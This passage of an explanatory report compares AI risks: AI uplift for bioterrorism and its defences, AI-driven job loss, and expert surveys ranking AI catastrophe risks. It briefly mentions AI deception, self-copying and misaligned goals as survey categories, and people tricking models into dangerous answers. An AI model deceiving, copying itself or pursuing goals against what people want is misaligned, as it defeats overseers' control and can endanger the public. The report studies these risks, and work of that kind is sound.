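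### Why test scores and hands-on results diverge

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tests as novices without it. There are several possible explanations for the contrast with the laboratory trial, and they have different implications for the future.

One is that experts write the test questions. They know the technical terms, include the relevant details and ask about one problem at a time. A beginner whose cell cultures are dying may not know which details matter, or notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models.

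Another is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not help much.

But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, which begins with choosing the right pieces from a supplied set, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, so the manual work looked like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of those 29 (41%)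 succeeded.

That figure is probably too high for the whole group, since people who chose well may also have been better with their hands. Still, much of the apparent lack of practical skill came from poor advice, and advice is improving. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more broadly that inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

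The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those numbers look low in light of the reanalysis. The forecasters had just learned that they had overestimated AI, and had earlier seen it pass a virology test years ahead of expectations.

### Newer models and trained users

Trials like Active Site's can't keep up with the technology. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), and developers had replaced the models by the time the results came out. Developers' own assessments are more current, though they mostly measure written work. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic published in 2026, biologists with doctorates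 scored 0.64 out of 1 on a virology planning task with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. None of the plans was fully workable.

In September 2026 Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company blocked the activity. Such research often has legitimate uses too, so the cases are not evidence of five planned attacks. But these users were scientists, whereas the largest laboratory trial tested only novices. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI may help trained biologists sooner than it helps people with less expertise.

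Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt an attack, compared with 20 million who have a science or engineering degree. On those estimates, the biologists still account for roughly two-thirds of today's risk from lone attackers, because they are about twenty times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and about ten times as likely to try.

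### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

Righetti's model estimates how many deaths would result from a gain in skill among "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without a state or a terrorist organisation behind them. It multiplies the number of people able to make and release a virus by the share who would try in a given year, then by the chance that the virus causes an epidemic, then by the deaths that would follow. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths, a lower threshold than the 100,000 in the forecasting surveys.

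Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make such a virus today, that there is about a 1% chance each year that one of them will release it, and that a release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. Multiplying the two rounded probabilities gives a 0.2% chance of an epidemic each year. A simulation using the full range of each estimate gives 0.15%.

In the AI scenario, the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza rises from 1% to 11%, and AI also helps with planning. The number of capable people grows to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic, before any new safeguards, rises to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

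Those 12,000 extra deaths a year come from an increase of 0.85 percentage points, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085), but the model's estimate is 2.5 million. The figures probably differ because 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards, while 2,000 and 14,000 are midpoints of the simulated results. Using the average would give about 21,000 extra deaths a year. As with the survey of AI researchers, the average is the better basis for expected harm, so the headline figure of 12,000 probably understates what the model implies.

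Righetti also converts the deaths into money at $8.75 million per life, a value the US government uses in cost-benefit analysis. At that value, 12,000 deaths a year come to $105 billion, which Righetti rounds to $100 billion. This estimate leaves out illness and economic damage.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates:

| Median estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic, today → AI scenario | Expected deaths a year, today → AI scenario |
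|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.0% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| The six experts alone | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

The experts' median estimates imply that AI adds about 2,000 deaths a year, a sixth of Righetti's figure. The experts had all read a draft of the study first, which may have drawn their answers towards it. The uncertainty within each estimate is larger than the gap between the two figures. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%.

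The least certain input is how many people would want to start an epidemic, which laboratory experiments can't settle. If AI also made an attack look more achievable, more people might try, and this would multiply the effect of any increase in their chance of success. Very large epidemics are another source of disagreement. Righetti finds that the average epidemic kills 1 to 4.5 million people, depending on the data, but only 0.4 to 1.1 million if epidemics that kill more than 100 million are left out. Forecasters think a deliberate epidemic that kills more than 100 million is much less likely than the history of natural disease would suggest. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, rates the problem as far larger than a figure of 14,000 deaths a year would suggest, because he thinks an engineered epidemic could kill over 90%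 of the population.

The model describes what would happen if AI reached a certain level, and the Active Site trial gives no sign that the AI models of mid-2025 had reached it. An increase of ten percentage points would have been hard to miss in a trial where about 6% succeeded, although the tasks were not identical. But the model leaves out larger terrorist groups and states. CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, considered large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term, but the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme, and AI could also help a future one.

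### Defences

The case for putting bioterrorism first depends less on its probability than on how much people could do about it. Todd calls pandemics "an unusually solvable problem" and suggests several defences. Laboratories could regularly sequence the genetic material in waste water and raise the alarm when anything grows exponentially, even a new virus. Governments could stockpile better protective equipment for essential workers to maintain food and power supplies. Ultraviolet lamps could sterilise the air in buildings until vaccines were ready.

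These measures don't have to be perfect. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and each of them infects three others. If everyone newly infected does the same, the tenth round of infections contains 59 million people. If masks and clean air prevent 70% of infections, each person infects only 0.9 others on average, and the tenth round contains about 350. The same equipment would also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory leaks, and AI may help the defenders too.

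Other measures aim to stop an attack before it starts. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and orders, and AI companies can make it harder to trick models into giving dangerous answers. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic would be 1.25%. With strong safeguards on AI and compulsory DNA screening, they put it at 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline. By these estimates, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds.

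The experts were forecasting what would happen if governments imposed safeguards, including a requirement that developers keep the most advanced models closed. A developer can't enforce its safeguards on a model that people have downloaded and run on their own machines. Current practice in the United States falls well short of what the experts were asked to consider. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes AI safeguards there as mostly voluntary, DNA screening as not binding on the whole market, and outbreak detection as too reactive.

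Covid-19 killed more than 20 million people and did over $10 trillion of damage, yet Todd still finds it unclear whether the world is better prepared for the next pandemic. If Covid-19 didn't persuade governments to buy the equipment, the obstacle may be political, and extra money solves political problems less reliably than engineering ones. Even so, the defences against pandemics are well understood, while there is no equally clear list of purchases that would keep a highly capable AI system under control.

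### Spending on pandemics and on AI safety

Pandemic defence has more money than AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, it receives $1 billion from philanthropy and probably under $10 billion in all. A comparable total for AI safety is hard to find, but 80,000 Hours counts about 1,000 people working on it. If each costs $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, the total is $300 million, not counting computing power. On this rough estimate, pandemic defence has between 3 and 33 times as much money.

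Both ends of that range are flawed. The lower end compares charitable money for pandemics with AI safety staff employed by companies, charities and governments, and the upper end uses an upper limit instead of an estimate. Taken at face value, though, the range means that under the formula that multiplies scale, tractability and neglectedness, an extra dollar for pandemic defence does as much good as one for AI safety only if scale times tractability is 3 to 33 times greater for pandemics. Better tractability could plausibly account for a factor of three, but a factor of 33 is much harder to justify, especially for someone who thinks AI could kill everyone and bioterrorism almost certainly couldn't.

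Some of the most useful measures also cost governments little. For example, a law requiring DNA screening mainly takes political effort, and the companies that do the screening bear most of the expense. For someone who can help pass such a law, legislators' willingness to act matters much more than the size of the existing budget.

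## How much harm could AI-driven job loss do?

Job loss is the only one of the three main candidates that governments measure every month. US national figures show little sign of job loss from AI so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports unemployment of 4.0%, or 6.9 million people, in November 2026, down from 4.5%, or 7.8 million, a year earlier.

Unemployment fell over the year because the labour force shrank by 1 million, as Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The number of people in work also fell, by about 120,000. If the share of adults working or looking for work had stayed at 62.5% instead of dropping to 61.8%, and none of the extra people had found jobs, unemployment would now be about 5.1%. But that share has barely moved since January, and people also leave the labour force to retire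 or study, so the drop is weak evidence that AI is steadily replacing workers.

Few workers report losing a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said this had happened to them since 2023. Three times as many credited AI with a promotion. Three per cent of the American labour force would still be about 5 million people. Workers can't always know why an employer let them go, though, and the survey question doesn't count anyone who couldn't get a job because the employer never advertised it.

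### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest change is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees each month through June 2026 at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or greatly speed up. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, and construction is not.

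Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths, it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall among young workers comes from weaker hiring, since those in exposed jobs are leaving or losing them less often than before.

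This effect is large, but workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs amount to at most about 1% of all employment. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job loss.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US: the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005–19 had continued. That total counts any departure from the old trend, including the effects of higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic.

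Studies disagree about whether unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, finds that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because workers in those occupations take longer to find a new job. Researchers measure exposure in several ways, which may account for the difference.

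Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined June, July and August, when most graduates start looking for work. It found no spike in unemployment compared with earlier summers, even after including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. This is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who hoped to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed.

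### Separating AI from other causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing makes companies hire less. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study in which job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some respect but differ in exposure to AI. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth.

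| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. The measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss an effect on office work. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked, which rates alone don't easily explain.

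Education matters much more. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the estimate with all three controls is too imprecise to rule out zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the textbook knowledge a degree provides, in which case holding education constant hides part of AI's effect.

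Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to other jobs and then fell by 30, so 13 points of the fall only reversed a pandemic boom. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the change. From 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of 13 points, while the national American Community Survey shows a gap of about 2.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public data to compare young workers with older ones, in exposed industries and in others, and finds a relative fall of 16% for the young in exposed industries. The same calculation gives falls of 15% to 18% for the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09, before chatbots existed. Young people tend to suffer first when companies stop hiring, whatever the reason. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns, and this time they haven't.

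A more direct test is to compare the hiring of young people at companies that use AI and companies that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. By December 2024, using a chatbot had changed neither earnings nor hours by more than 2% on average. Entry-level employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark as well, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. However, the records end before the AI agents of 2026. A comparison between companies also can't detect an effect that reaches all of them, for example if companies that haven't yet adopted AI stop hiring because they expect to adopt it.

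On this evidence, AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring somewhat, mainly since 2024, by which time models were capable enough to plausibly have this effect. How much of the fall is due to AI remains unclear.

### Will people find other work?

Today's data are little help in predicting the effects of an AI system that could do most jobs. The dispute over those effects begins with the difference between a task and a job.

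A job consists of many tasks, and AI usually takes over some of them first. If AI takes over 40% of accountants' work, the same amount of accounting requires only 60% as many accountants. If accounting then becomes cheaper and clients buy 20% more of it, employment falls to 72% of its old level (1.2 × 0.6), but if they buy twice as much, employment rises to 120%. Automating tasks can therefore shrink or expand an occupation, depending on how much more people buy when the price falls.

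This makes productivity studies hard to interpret. SIEPR describes one in which an AI assistant raised output at a call centre by 15% overall and by 30% among less skilled staff. That makes each beginner more valuable to the call centre, but it also needs fewer of them unless it gets more calls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to take over tasks, with no similar fall where they mostly use it as an aid.

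Economists who expect the labour market to adjust rely mainly on history. Earlier technologies eliminated some occupations, but new ones appeared and total employment grew. There are already small signs of new work: at Danish workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. Some economists also expect AI's effects to be small. Humlum and Vestergaard note that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, predicts AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. A total gain of less than 1% would leave plenty of time to adjust.

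The speed of job losses matters even if new jobs do appear. If AI eliminated 30 million American jobs over 20 years, 1.5 million people a year would need new work. Over three years, it would be 10 million a year, more than the total number of unemployed people today. Adoption surveys so far suggest a slower pace than the three-year case. About 20% of American firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau, and many are still experimenting.

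The historical argument also depends on people being better than machines at the new jobs. A power loom couldn't do the office work that weavers' grandchildren went on to do, but an AI system that learns new work as quickly as people do could take the new jobs too. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sees "a decent possibility" of large and lasting job loss because AI replicates human thinking so broadly. In 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment of 4.0% doesn't refute that prediction, since the five years run to 2030. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected more displacement by now, according to Fairlie and Wu.

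Some economists also take the possibility of lasting job loss seriously. In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can rise forever if there are always harder tasks that machines can't yet do, but wages collapse once machines can do everything people can. Whether job loss lasts therefore depends more on how capable AI becomes than on labour economics.

Human jobs might survive even then, because computing power is limited and companies would use it where it earns the most. But wages would be less protected. If AI can do an hour's worth of a bookkeeper's work for $2, employers have little reason to pay a person more than $2 for it. Work that customers want a human to do, such as caring for the elderly, would be an exception.

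### Converting job loss into deaths

One possible way to weigh job losses against deaths is to use surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. A change of one point for one person for one year is called a point-year.

Suppose 10 million people lose their jobs for a year and each rates life 0.7 points lower as a result. Together they lose 7 million point-years. Someone who dies and misses 40 years at 6 points loses 240 point-years. On these assumptions, the unemployment does as much harm as about 29,000 deaths (7 million divided by 240).

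The inputs are reasonable but debatable. A fall of 0.7 points is close to the estimate from British surveys in *The Origins of Happiness* (2018), by the economist Andrew Clark and colleagues. Americans' average rating is nearer 7 than 6. A loss of forty years per death fits a disease that kills people of all ages, but Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who lost far fewer years. Adding 10 million people to today's unemployed would raise the American rate to about 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range. At 20%, the top of the range, about 27 million more people would be out of work than today.

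| Assumptions | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|
| 10 million people, 0.7 points, one year; a death costs 40 years at 6 points | 29,000 |
| Unemployment costs 0.4 points | 17,000 |
| A death costs 40 years at 7 points | 25,000 |
| Only satisfaction above 2 points counts as a benefit of being alive | 44,000 |
| A death costs 10 years | 117,000 |
| Unemployment lasts ten years | 292,000 |
| 27 million people, for ten years | 788,000 |

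The result depends most on how many people lose their jobs and for how long, which is exactly what economists disagree about.

Expected harm is each of these figures multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of the first case amounts to about 15,000 expected deaths, similar to the 12,000 a year that AI might add through bioterrorism in Righetti's model. The expected harm from loss of control is far larger if the researchers' median estimate is right, since it implies 400 million expected deaths. Matching that would take 137 billion person-years of unemployment, or the world's entire workforce of about 3.7 billion people out of work for 37 years. But a 0.01% risk of extinction implies 800,000 expected deaths, about as many as ten years of 20% unemployment would cause in the United States alone. Job losses in other countries would add to the deaths from unemployment.

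The conversion leaves out some factors that would raise the estimated harm of job loss and others that would lower it. Clark and colleagues estimated the fall in life satisfaction with income held constant, so lost pay would add to the 0.7-point fall. A government can replace pay, but money alone doesn't restore the purpose and status that work gave people. Estimates from ordinary unemployment may also be a poor guide to those losses. Being out of work might carry less shame if a third of the neighbours were also unemployed, but it could hurt more if nobody expected to work again.

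The conversion also leaves out what AI produces. Suppose an insurer replaces a claims handler who costs $60,000 a year with AI that costs $6,000. Customers still get their claims handled, and the insurer saves $54,000 a year. A death from a pandemic creates no such saving. In principle, part of the money could make up the handler's lost income, but only if someone passes it on.

### Proposed remedies

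Some remedies aim to keep people in work. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If a worker moves from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one and the insurance covers half the gap, the worker receives $10,000 a year for as long as the scheme allows. This helps only people who can find another job. Amodei also proposes tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and accepts that such policies may make the economy less efficient.

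Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. In *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, Pringle (2026) reports Gates's argument that employers pay payroll tax on workers but can usually write off robots as an expense. A tax would slow the replacement of workers and raise money for retraining and support. When Gates first suggested a robot tax in 2017, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress". Gates replies that a richer society can accept some inefficiency to keep people employed.

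In Hutchinson (2026), *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni compares taxing tokens to taxing keystrokes on a typewriter. A hospital that uses AI to read more scans would pay the tax even if it dismissed nobody, and companies could avoid it by switching to foreign models. Etzioni finds a tax on robots that replace workers more sensible, though someone would have to decide which robots qualify.

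If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, governments would need to provide long-term income support. Amodei suggests a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Even a scheme limited to displaced workers would be expensive, though not impossible. Paying 27 million of them $30,000 a year would cost $810 billion, or between 2% and 3% of current American output, and output would probably be higher in an economy with such capable AI.

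Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, thinks full employment should come before cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. These jobs would give people more purpose and status than cash payments would, if the work was worth doing.

### Why people rank job loss so differently

People who put job loss first argue that it is near, likely and would affect a great many people. It only requires companies to buy the cheaper option, not a terrorist or an AI system with goals of its own. In a Pew survey that Pringle cites, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. The harm may also outlast the unemployment itself, since people who miss out on a first job miss the training and experience that lead to the next one.

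Those who rank job loss low reply that governments already have tools to deal with it. Labour ministries, central banks and trade unions all work on unemployment, so by the formula for comparing problems, an extra dollar probably achieves less here than in a neglected field. They also argue that job loss is reversible, unlike deaths in a pandemic, because even late support can help people who have lost their jobs.

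This reply is convincing for a slow or temporary disruption, but less so for a lasting one. Employment recovers after a recession because companies need workers again, and they wouldn't if AI kept getting cheaper and better. People would then depend on governments to keep sharing the gains, after workers had lost the power to strike and the owners of AI had become much richer. Support would also have to arrive quickly, but payroll and income taxes would bring in less just as more people needed help, and legislatures can take years to pass a new tax.

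## What do experts put first when they compare many risks at once?

Most estimates for loss of control, bioterrorism and job loss come from different people answering different questions, so they need a lot of converting before they can be compared. Some researchers have instead asked the same people about many risks at once. The largest recent study of this kind covers 24 risks from AI. A 2022 forecasting tournament covered nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and the World Economic Forum's yearly survey covers risks ranging from trade wars to the loss of species. Participants in these three projects put different risks first, partly because the organisers measured different things.

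### The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the extra rounds let people who misread a definition correct themselves. The study recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

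For each risk in their field, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If an expert puts 5 points on level 1, 10 on level 2, 35 on level 3, 30 on level 4 and 20 on level 5, the mean severity is 3.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, close to the panel's figures for the leading risks. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no new precautions against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

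The first five rows of the table show the risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. For comparison, the table also includes misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that conflict with what people want.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
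| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | below 3.44 | about 17% | 9% |

None of the top five matches loss of control, bioterrorism or job loss exactly. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines engineered pathogens with malware and autonomous weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI system with the wrong goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" is a race that leads companies or countries to release unsafe systems, so it is more a cause of harm than a kind of harm. If a company rushed to release a model that then helped someone build a deadly virus, the same deaths could count under all three headings.

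Misalignment is the closest match to loss of control. The experts thought it more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, yet it ranked lower on mean severity. This happens because the five severity levels are equally spaced while the harms they stand for are not. Level 3 includes anything from 1 to 99 deaths, and level 5 begins at a million. A risk certain to kill 50 people has a mean severity of 3, and so does one with an even chance of doing nothing or killing a million people, though the second has an expected death toll 10,000 times higher. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide to expected harm than the severity ranking, though it has problems too.

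### How precautions change the order

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each), and power centralization and "inequality and unemployment" (11% each). Misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, fell to 9%, which put it below the category that includes job loss.

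A lead of two percentage points is small, given that the business-as-usual estimates in the table have margins of error of around five points either way. Saeri and colleagues also left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The risks that started highest also had the most room to fall, so proportional drops are more useful to compare. Competitive dynamics fell by about 58%, misalignment by 47%, dangerous capabilities by 44%, weapons and cyberattacks by 43%, and power centralization by 39%. The experts apparently thought that modest efforts would reduce competitive dynamics the most and power centralization the least. One suggested that AI developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company and police each other through it. Another noted that safety measures don't address market dominance and that competition law works slowly.

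This is only indirect evidence about tractability, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. They also didn't ask how much money each risk already receives. Their results are therefore much more useful for judging which AI risks would do the most harm than for deciding where to spend additional money.

### What counted as a catastrophe

A risk could reach the top level of the scale by causing more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, civil rights or privacy. A pandemic would probably qualify because of the number of deaths, and job loss because of the financial losses. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year spent a year out of work, they would lose $100 billion in total. This would count as a catastrophe on the scale even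 if the rest of society was flourishing.

Those two thresholds are far apart. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used for bioterrorism, $100 billion is worth about 11,400 lives, so the threshold of a million deaths is nearly 88 times as high. The gap is even wider with the life-satisfaction method from the discussion of job loss, where a million people being out of work for a year is equivalent to about 2,900 deaths.

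The gap could reverse the ranking of job loss and misalignment. If every job-loss catastrophe caused just $100 billion in damage and every misalignment catastrophe killed a million people, an 11% chance of the first would be equivalent to about 1,250 expected deaths, while a 9% chance of the second would mean 90,000. Real catastrophes would vary in size, and we can't tell from the study how much of either percentage is the chance of mass death.

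Slow, continuing losses also count. A loss of $100 billion over five years is only $20 billion a year, and some experts thought that scams and cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial run because some existing harms already exceeded it. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm done by a biased AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. These two totals can differ greatly if the alternative is also bad.

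The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. These chances can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap and have common causes, and Saeri and colleagues warn against doing so. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the risks overlapped completely, the total would be no higher than the largest of them, 21.5%.

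### Who rated which risks

Each expert gave probabilities only for risks in their own field. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems, with 66 for inequality and unemployment and 125 for misalignment. The ranking therefore compares the opinions of different groups, and people who specialise in a danger may well worry about it more than others do. Some participants had also volunteered through a public form.

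All the experts were asked to choose, from 24 risks, the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so experts chose even the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict.

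The votes also depend on how the survey divided risks into categories. It had separate entries for deliberate disinformation and for the loss of a shared reality. A single combined entry would have received between 22.1%, if the same people chose both, and 43.7%, if nobody chose both. At the upper end, information risks would clearly have been the panel's top choice.

The answers predate the incidents of 2026, and at least one of the reasons behind them is out of date. An expert who thought a misalignment catastrophe "quite likely" without new precautions made a conservative forecast that by 2030 models would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. On METR's trend, public models would reach 80-hour tasks in 2027, though METR's measure requires success only half the time.

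### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Delphi panel compared AI risks only with one another. The main source for comparing them with nuclear war and pandemics is still the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

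Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and rewarded the most accurate. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives median estimates for the period to 2100, from Hadshar, Williams and the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

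| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.01% (includes natural pathogens) |

The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%. The last figure in the table comes from only seven biorisk experts, some of whom the organisers recruited through groups concerned with existential risk. The organisers also kept questions about pathogen catastrophes out of the main tournament because they feared a written debate would spread dangerous ideas. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys and gave no reasons.

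The superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear war differently depending on whether the question was about catastrophe or extinction. They thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. Dividing their medians suggests that roughly 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction (0.38 ÷ 2.13), compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. Based on these figures, someone who cares mainly about people alive today could put nuclear war first, while someone who gives great weight to future generations could put AI first.

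Participants also divided hypothetical resources, and both groups assigned AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers. But when the superforecasters divided $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks, their answers after the tournament put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded at the margin.

### How accurate were the forecasters?

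By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

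Both groups underestimated how fast AI would advance. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and the experts gave 8.6%. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheap green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air to advance faster than they did.

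The institute found no pattern of agreement about long-term risks among the more accurate forecasters. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero.

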